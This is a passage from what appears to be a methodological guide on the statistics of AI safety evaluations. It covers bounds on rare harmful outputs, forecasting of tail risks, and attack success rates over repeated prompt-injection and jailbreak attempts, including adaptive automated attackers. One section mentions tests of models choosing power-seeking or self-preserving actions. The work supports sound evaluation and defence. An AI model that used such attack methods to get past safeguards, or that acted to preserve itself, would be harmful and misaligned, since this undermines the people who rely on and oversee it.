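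The last two rows concern similar tasks. Using one average per combination treats the same task with four scaffolds as four separate tasks, so the half-width of 2.6 points is probably too small. If every task had the same outcome with all scaffolds, the 769 combinations would count as only about 192 tasks, and the half-width would be 5.1 points. The correct half-width lies between 2.6 and 5.1 points. The pooled calculation is again wrong for both purposes.

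Making one attempt per combination instead of four would have increased the half-width from 2.6 points to about 2.8. Repetition again helps more when comparing two versions on the same tasks. With a single scaffold and about 195 eligible tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be about 1.3 points. By the formula above, four runs of each version could detect a difference of 2.6 points, and detecting a difference of one point would take 27 runs of each.

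The harm rate covers only attempts that finished, because Feng and colleagues reran any attempt that exceeded its time limit or failed for technical reasons. If slow attempts are harmful more often than fast ones, the measured rate is too low in all four runs.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports a smaller check on another agent safety test, with three runs of 60 cases in 30 risk categories. The overall rate of successful attacks stayed fairly stable. It also reports that 27 of the categories changed by at most one case between runs, but this is weak evidence of stability because each category has only two cases on average.

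### When few attempts cause harm

Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm often enough for these formulas to work. They become unreliable for an agent that causes harm in 1% of attempts. A run of 200 tasks would contain two harmful attempts on average, and 13% of runs would contain none, so the number of harmful attempts per run would not follow a bell-shaped curve.

The number of attempts grows as well. To detect a change in the harm rate from p₁ to p₂ with the same error risks as before, an evaluator needs approximately

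attempts per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

if every task carries the same risk. A fall from 20% to 10% requires about 196 attempts with each version, or one run of 200 tasks. A fall from 1% to 0.5% also halves the rate, but requires about 4,700 attempts, or 24 runs. The median attempt in the study by Feng and colleagues took 185 seconds, so the larger comparison would need about 240 hours of running time for each version.

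## No harmful answer in 520 prompts: bounding a rare failure

AdvBench, one of the public collections that Larsen used, contains 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model answers each request once and the judge finds no harmful answers. As in the earlier example of 500 harmless answers, the usual standard error is 0, so the normal interval has no width and the evaluator needs another way to bound the harm rate.

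### The highest rate that fits a clean result

A model with harm rate p gives n independent harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 520, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one answer in 174. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no harmful answers.

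The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this *rule of three* for medical researchers in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation with no complications so far.

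Solving for n gives the number of clean answers needed to exclude a particular rate, n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p):

| Harm rate to exclude | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The last figure is more than four times the number of answers in Larsen's whole study.

The evaluator has to fix n in advance. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, points out that anyone who decides when to stop based on the results needs a confidence sequence instead. For example, an evaluator who restarts the count after every harmful answer will eventually see 299 harmless answers in a row from a model with a harm rate of 1%, after about 1,900 answers on average. A sounder plan is to allow for one harmful answer from the start, which raises the number of answers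 needed to exclude a rate of 1% from 299 to 473. In the AdvBench example, a single harmful answer would raise the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%.

The bound also rises when the evaluator makes several claims at once. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) start from a simple extension of the rule of three, ln(M/0.05)/n, which bounds the rates of M unseen kinds of event together. If a judge checks each of the 520 answers for ten kinds of harm and finds none, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that all ten rates are below about 1.0%.

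All these figures assume a judge that recognises every harmful answer. A judge that misses half of them doubles the bound.

### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The bound of 0.57% puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is higher, at 1 − 0.025^(1/520), or 0.71%.

The *Wilson* interval corrects the normal one by computing the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from the observed share. It contains every p within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed share. With no harmful answers, this means p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives an upper end of 1.96²/(n + 1.96²).

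A Bayesian interval needs a prior. A uniform prior treats all harm rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and after n clean answers the probability that the rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^(n + 1). The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. For 520 clean answers the results are:

| Method | 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | 0% |
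| Wilson | 0% to 0.73% | 0.52% |
| Exact | 0% to 0.71% | 0.57% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.005% to 0.71% | 0.57% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.0001% to 0.48% | 0.37% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had close to their target coverage at every size, while exact intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or Bayesian method.

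Their advice concerns average coverage over all possible scores, but a claim of safety calls for more caution. A model with a harm rate of 0.53% has a 6% chance of giving no harmful answers on 520 prompts, and the one-sided Wilson bound would then be too low. The exact bound has at most the stated 5% risk of being too low, and at this sample size it is only slightly higher than the Wilson bound.

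The choice of prior matters more than it appears from the table. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions, especially in further predictions. After 520 clean answers, the uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the next 520 will also be clean, while the Jeffreys prior implies 71%. The paper recommends a prior based on real information, which for a language model might come from tests of earlier versions.

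### Fifty-two prompts, ten answers each

An evaluator could also collect 520 answers by sending 52 prompts ten times each. If each prompt either always or never produces a harmful answer, all ten answers to a prompt give the same result, and the test has only 52 independent results. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/52), or 5.6%.

For a claim about similar prompts, the worst case is that each prompt's ten answers are either all harmful or all clean. A prompt that produces harm with probability x gives ten clean answers with probability (1 − x)^10, which is at most 1 − x. Fifty-two independently chosen prompts therefore give only clean answers with probability at most (1 − p)^52, where p is the average harm rate across such prompts. The evaluator can therefore report 5.6% as a 95% upper confidence bound on p without knowing how consistent the model is.

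The bound of 0.57% holds for the average rate of harmful answers on these 52 prompts alone, as long as repeated answers are independent. If the risk differs between prompts, the bound is higher than necessary, because for a given average rate, getting no harmful answers is most likely when all prompts carry the same risk.

Prompts that share a template reduce the information further, as they do for any clustered score. A published result can also leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that readers cannot recover the rate per answer from these figures. The rate was 0.24% if each of the four prompts produced one harmful answer, and 1.2% if each produced five.

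### From a harm rate to failures in use

The expected number of harmful answers is the number of requests multiplied by the harm rate. If a service receives a million requests like AdvBench's each day, a harm rate of 0.57% means about 5,700 harmful answers a day. Finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts does not rule out any smaller number. If only one request in 1,000 is like AdvBench's, the service would need a billion requests a day to reach 5,700 harmful answers.

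Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day with a harm rate of one in a million, so the expected number of failures is one per day. In a footnote, they treat this number as approximately the chance of at least one failure in a day. But that chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63%, because some days have several failures and others have none. The two numbers are close only when both are small.

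To show with 95% confidence that a model gives fewer than one harmful answer per million uses on average, an evaluator needs about three million test answers with no harmful ones among them. In general, showing that a failure is this rare takes about three times as many test answers as the number of uses the claim covers.

### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change the mind of someone who is unsure which of two harm rates a model has. If one rate is p and the other is half of p, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

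[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

For someone who starts with even odds, the results are:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean answers | Clean answers for a tenfold change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 50% | 460,514 |

The required change in the odds depends on how bad each mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay should ask for a hundredfold change. That takes 915 harmless answers when the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

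Kaur applied this reasoning to eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough that finding no harmful answers would rule out a harm rate of 1%, and none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder. If the harm rate falls from 1% in one model to 0.5% in the other, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference, and the largest suite has a 59% chance.

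Kaur calculated the audit's figures from the suites' sizes and assumed harm rates, without using any results from the suites. XSTest contributes 250 safe prompts that measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also treated all prompts as independent. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, acknowledges most of these limits and credits the core formula to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

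Kaur makes the surprising claim that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is true but easy to misread, because both results favour a lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers on average and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single one favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer favours the higher rate, and on a logarithmic scale this evidence is 1.7 times as strong as the evidence a clean result gives for the lower rate.

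Assuming a maximum of 100,000 prompts, Kaur also argues that no test can even double the odds in favour of the lower rate when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones can avoid this limit. If a determined attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack changes the odds ninefold, about as much as 4,400 clean answers do when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. These success rates are hypothetical, and to estimate the rate for unsafe models, an evaluator would have to try the attack on a model known to be unsafe.

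### Measuring small probabilities directly

Angell and colleagues measured the harm rates of individual prompts by collecting 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests at temperature 0 and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them at temperature 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the most cautious of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

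With so many answers, even a very reliable judge can produce misleading results. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of the requests will receive at least one such label. Angell and colleagues name judge errors as a limitation, but these percentages are not corrected for them.

Their method for reducing the number of answers is *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it complies more often, sample from this unsafe version, and give each harmful answer a weight:

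weight = probability of the answer under the original model/probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version produces a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's harm rate. In tests, this estimate matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

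Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, and the unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method, warns that the unsafe version could learn to insult people with one particular word, and the estimate would then miss insults that the original makes with another.

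### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

The harm rate of one prompt still leaves open how bad the worst prompt among millions will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, estimate this by extrapolation. They first measure the *elicitation probability* of every test prompt, which is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score,

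ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls along a straight line when the score is high. Jones and colleagues fit this line and extend it to rarer prompts.

A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a 10⁻⁶ probability of a harmful answer and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 reaches 10^−1.5, or 3%, and one in 100,000 reaches 10^−0.75, or 18%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

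To check their method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a bell-shaped curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250. It also forecast too low a value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for their method, which matters because a low forecast creates false confidence.

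Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model can compute. In practice, harmful answers can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But this test required at least a million answers, so forecasting reduces the number of prompts needed but not necessarily the number of answers. When each of 520 prompts has only one answer and none is harmful, there is nothing to extrapolate from.

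They also tested whether some system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no prompt in the sample had made the harmful choice the more likely one. Answers to such questions may not predict what a model does in open-ended use.

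Later results were less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a line fitted to the top 50 of 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among another 2,050 prompts by a factor of about 60.

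According to Schwarzer and Niekum, random variation among the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, but the forecast becomes too low when the scores rise faster than a straight line or when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks. Jones and colleagues generated all the requests for a substance in much the same way, while real users write many kinds of prompts. This difference may explain why the two studies found errors in opposite directions.

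Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its failures follow the line. In a game where a small model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk, for example if the model learns to reveal the password later in its answer.

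### Which prompts the number covers

The rule of three assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the two collections had a text similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and only 0.06 with the real queries. But ordinary queries are a poor guide to what attackers send, so the comparison does not show that the collections differ from real attacks.

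Forecasting requires the same match between test and deployment, and the line must also stay straight well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Importance sampling requires no assumption about other prompts if the claim concerns one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase the requests, one harm probability for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest risks among the rest, with good results. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the remaining 70% also had versions in the 30% used for prediction. This made the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

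*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour under an artificial distribution of prompts. It searches this distribution in stages, each starting from the most extreme results so far, and multiplies the shares of prompts that pass each stage. Three stages that each keep a tenth of the prompts therefore give a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needs only the model's answers and can work with as few as 200 evaluations. So far it has measured overlong and repetitive output. Its results can be used to compare models, but they do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

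Real conversations come closer to deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed the last answer and had a new model write its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tested four models on about 1.3 million conversations and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real usage. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, according to a post about the study.

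If one model had answered all 1.3 million conversations without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 2.3 per million. This bound still assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt to a new model and that users may find new purposes for a more capable one.

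## Attack success over repeated attempts

A harm rate is an average, and collecting more answers makes its estimate more precise. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so what the evaluator measures depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

An attack success rate needs a stated number of attempts, k. The threat determines k, for instance by how many times someone can try before the provider closes the account. A larger k represents a more persistent attacker. The evaluator separately chooses m, the number of attempts to collect on each task, and can raise it to make the estimate more precise.

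### Estimating success in k attempts from m

Suppose c of the m attempts at a task succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues use two estimators from earlier work on coding models and agents:

success at least once in k attempts = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

success in all k attempts = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals 0 when b is larger than a. The evaluator computes the estimate for each task and averages over tasks.

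The first formula gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success. If one of ten attempts succeeds and k is 5, 126 of the 252 possible sets leave out the success, so the estimate is 50%. The estimator is unbiased because each set of k independent attempts has the right chance of containing a success, so the average over all sets is right in expectation. Putting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − x)^k would give 41%. For a single task, using the observed rate this way gives estimates that are too low on average for at least one success, and too high for success in all k attempts.

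Both estimators need m to be at least k, since otherwise there is no set of k attempts to examine. No unbiased estimator can avoid this requirement, because the chance of failing k times is (1 − x)^k, a polynomial of degree k in x, while the expected value of any estimate from m attempts is a polynomial of degree at most m. When m equals k, the estimate for each task is 0 or 1, depending on whether any attempt succeeded, and a larger m makes it less noisy.

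In ten runs, the coding agent that combined DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a single-attempt success rate of 34.4%. By these estimators, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. This includes 15.5% that it would solve in all five attempts and 37.4% that it would solve in some but not all.

If these were attacks instead of coding tasks, a developer could truthfully report a success rate of 53% after five attempts, counting any success, or 16%, requiring all five to succeed. The first figure matters to an attacker who can retry. The second measures how reliable an attack is, which matters to an attacker who gets only one chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the stricter definition, under which all k attempts must succeed. That rate falls as k grows, so a low value is not evidence that a model withstands persistent attackers.

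### Why the average rate is not enough

When a developer publishes only the average success rate p, a reader can estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this assumes that all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time in 10 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 90. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula gives 40% for ten attempts. The true figure is about 10%, because the attacker almost certainly succeeds in the 10 vulnerable scenarios and never succeeds in the rest.

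If attempts within a scenario are independent and equally likely to succeed, estimating success over repeated attempts from the average per-attempt success rate always gives too high a result when scenarios differ. This is because the curve 1 − (1 − x)^k, where x is the per-attempt success rate and k is the number of attempts, flattens as x rises, so scenarios that are already easy to attack gain little from more attempts.

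For the coding agent above, the shortcut gives 88% for at least one success in five attempts instead of 52.9%. The corresponding formula for success in all five, p^5, gives 0.5% instead of 15.5%. The same error appears in the safety test by Feng and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 19.1% of attempts. From that rate, the shortcut predicts at least one harmful attempt out of four in 57% of the combinations of task and scaffold, but the actual share was 25%.

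The shortcut is correct for an attacker who picks a new scenario at random each time and doesn't care which one succeeds. In the example with 100 scenarios, ten such attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success. Someone who sends the same malicious email to many different companies is closer to this case than someone who keeps attacking one company.

### System cards by number of attempts

Developers publish such figures mainly for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In a 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results at several attempt counts, while OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google reported no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.

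Anthropic reported four suitable tests in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The table compares the shortcut with the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once. All the results come from models that reasoned before answering and ran without Anthropic's extra filters against prompt injection.

| Test | Model | Success per attempt | Attempts (k) | Shortcut | Reported |
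|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Public benchmark | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 10 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Public benchmark | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Public benchmark | Fable 5 | 0.6% | 10 | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Public benchmark | Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Web browsing | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |
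| Coding | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 68% |
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 200 | 100% | 78% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 7% |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% |

The shortcut is fairly accurate on the public benchmark because success is rare and k is small. As long as k times x is well below 1 in every scenario, each attempt adds about the same amount to the chance of success, and differences between scenarios hardly matter. Rounding makes the Fable 5.1 result uninformative, since a rate that rounds to 0.1% could give anything from 0.7% to 2.2% after 15 attempts. But for Fable 5, even the lowest rate that rounds to 0.6% would give 7.9% after 15 attempts, clearly more than the reported 6.5%.

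The averages may not be comparable. In a separate breakdown of the same benchmark, Anthropic gives success rates of 1.13% and 1.43% for two groups of Fable 5's attempts, depending on which model answered. Both are about twice the 0.6% for a single attempt. One calculation may weight every attempt equally and the other every scenario. Publishing c and m for each scenario would let readers check this and compute the result for any k up to m.

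In the browsing test, the shortcut's estimate is far too high because the successes were concentrated. The attacker had ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and all 29 successes came from 10 of the scenarios. When successes are few, concentration can even change which model looks safer, as it does in the computer-use test. Opus 5 had five successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, and Fable 5.1 had two, in different scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer if we count successful attempts, but Opus 5 looks safer if we count scenarios with at least one success. Anthropic considers the per-attempt difference indistinguishable from noise, and the difference between one scenario and two is no stronger evidence.

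The coding figures are also imprecise, despite 8,000 attempts per model. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, so the rate of success within 200 attempts is based on only 40 observations, one per scenario. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in 31 of the 40, which gives an estimate of 78% for similar scenarios, with a half-width of about 13 points. Narrowing this to 5 points would take about 270 scenarios. An evaluator who needs only this figure can save effort by stopping each scenario at its first success, but the average success rate per attempt then needs a different calculation.

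These results describe Anthropic's whole system more than the model named in the table. Its classifiers pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the Fable 5.1 coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that its results are similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic also upgraded Fable 5.1 in November, as described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

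### Extending the growth curve

Collecting 1,000 attempts per scenario is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own unknown success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging over this distribution gives

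success at least once in k attempts = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. For large k, the share of requests that have not yet produced a success shrinks in proportion to k^−α. This is much slower than under the shortcut, where each further attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining requests.

Figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how much the estimated success rate over many attempts depends on the assumed distribution. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The shortcut, which treats each attempt as independent with the same 4.7% chance of success, gives a close estimate of 38% for ten attempts but 99% for 100.

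A beta distribution with α ≈ 1.15 and β ≈ 23 matches the first two figures and gives a success rate of about 85% for 100 attempts. A cruder model, in which 61% of scenarios have a 7.7% chance of success per attempt and the rest are immune, also matches them. It gives 61% for 100 attempts, much closer to the reported 63%. The two models fit equally well up to ten attempts, but for 1,000 attempts the beta distribution gives 99% and the cruder model still gives 61%.

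*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a similar problem in its own data. Some harmful behaviours appeared on nearly every attempt, and many never appeared in 100 attempts. A single beta distribution could not represent both groups. The paper therefore added a group with a success probability of exactly zero, but the fit was still poor.

A zero-probability group is also hard to verify. A scenario with a success probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The success curves in *Depth, Not Breadth* were still rising at 100 attempts. Such curves can support claims about attackers with up to 100 attempts, but estimates beyond that depend mostly on the assumed distribution.

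Part of the growth may come from the judge, because the risk of at least one false positive also rises with the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated harmful requests unchanged. The apparent success rate was 100% when the judge only looked for typical refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Since one genuine success per scenario is enough, a person can check the apparent successes in each scenario until one proves real. This check matters more for repeated sampling than for an average success rate, which a false-positive rate of 1% raises by at most one percentage point.

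### Attackers who learn

The estimators for k attempts assume that the attempts are interchangeable. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker fails 100 times while learning about the model, then succeeds in 10 of the next 100 attempts. With m = 200 attempts and c = 10 successes, the estimator gives a 41% chance of success within ten attempts, but an attacker who had not yet learned about the model would have almost no chance of succeeding that early.

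For an adaptive attacker, the independent repetition is the whole attack, from the first attempt until the attacker succeeds or gives up. The evaluator restarts the attacker without any memory of earlier attacks, records which attempt succeeded first, and reports the share of attacks that succeeded by attempt k. A sequence of 200 attempts counts as one observation, much as the iterations in one execution of a Java program are averaged into one execution mean. If the attacker uses what it learned in one scenario in the next, the scenarios are not independent either.

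Much of the learning can also happen before the test. In Anthropic's coding test, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker with longer training on more varied attacks. These are the results for both, again without the extra filters and with reasoning turned on:

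| Model | Success per attempt, first attacker | Success per attempt, stronger attacker | Scenarios with a success, first attacker | Scenarios with a success, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 7 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker and worse against the stronger one. More attempts by the first attacker would have given more precise estimates of its success rates but would not have revealed this reversal. The attacker is a fixed setting of the experiment, like the judge, and its strength can matter far more than the number of repetitions. Willison (2026) similarly notes that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts do not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

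A very large k can hide differences between models. Per attempt, the stronger attacker succeeded almost five times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but within 200 attempts it succeeded in nearly every scenario against both. Reporting several values of k avoids this problem.

Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. An evaluator can include detection in the calculation instead of fixing k. If each attempt succeeds with probability x, and the provider detects and blocks the attacker after each failure with probability d, the chance of success before being blocked is

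x/(x + d − xd)

With x = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%, compared with 63% for an attacker who can make 100 attempts without being blocked. The formula applies to one scenario, so the evaluator has to compute the chance for each scenario and then average the results. The formula also assumes that a blocked attacker cannot return with a new account.
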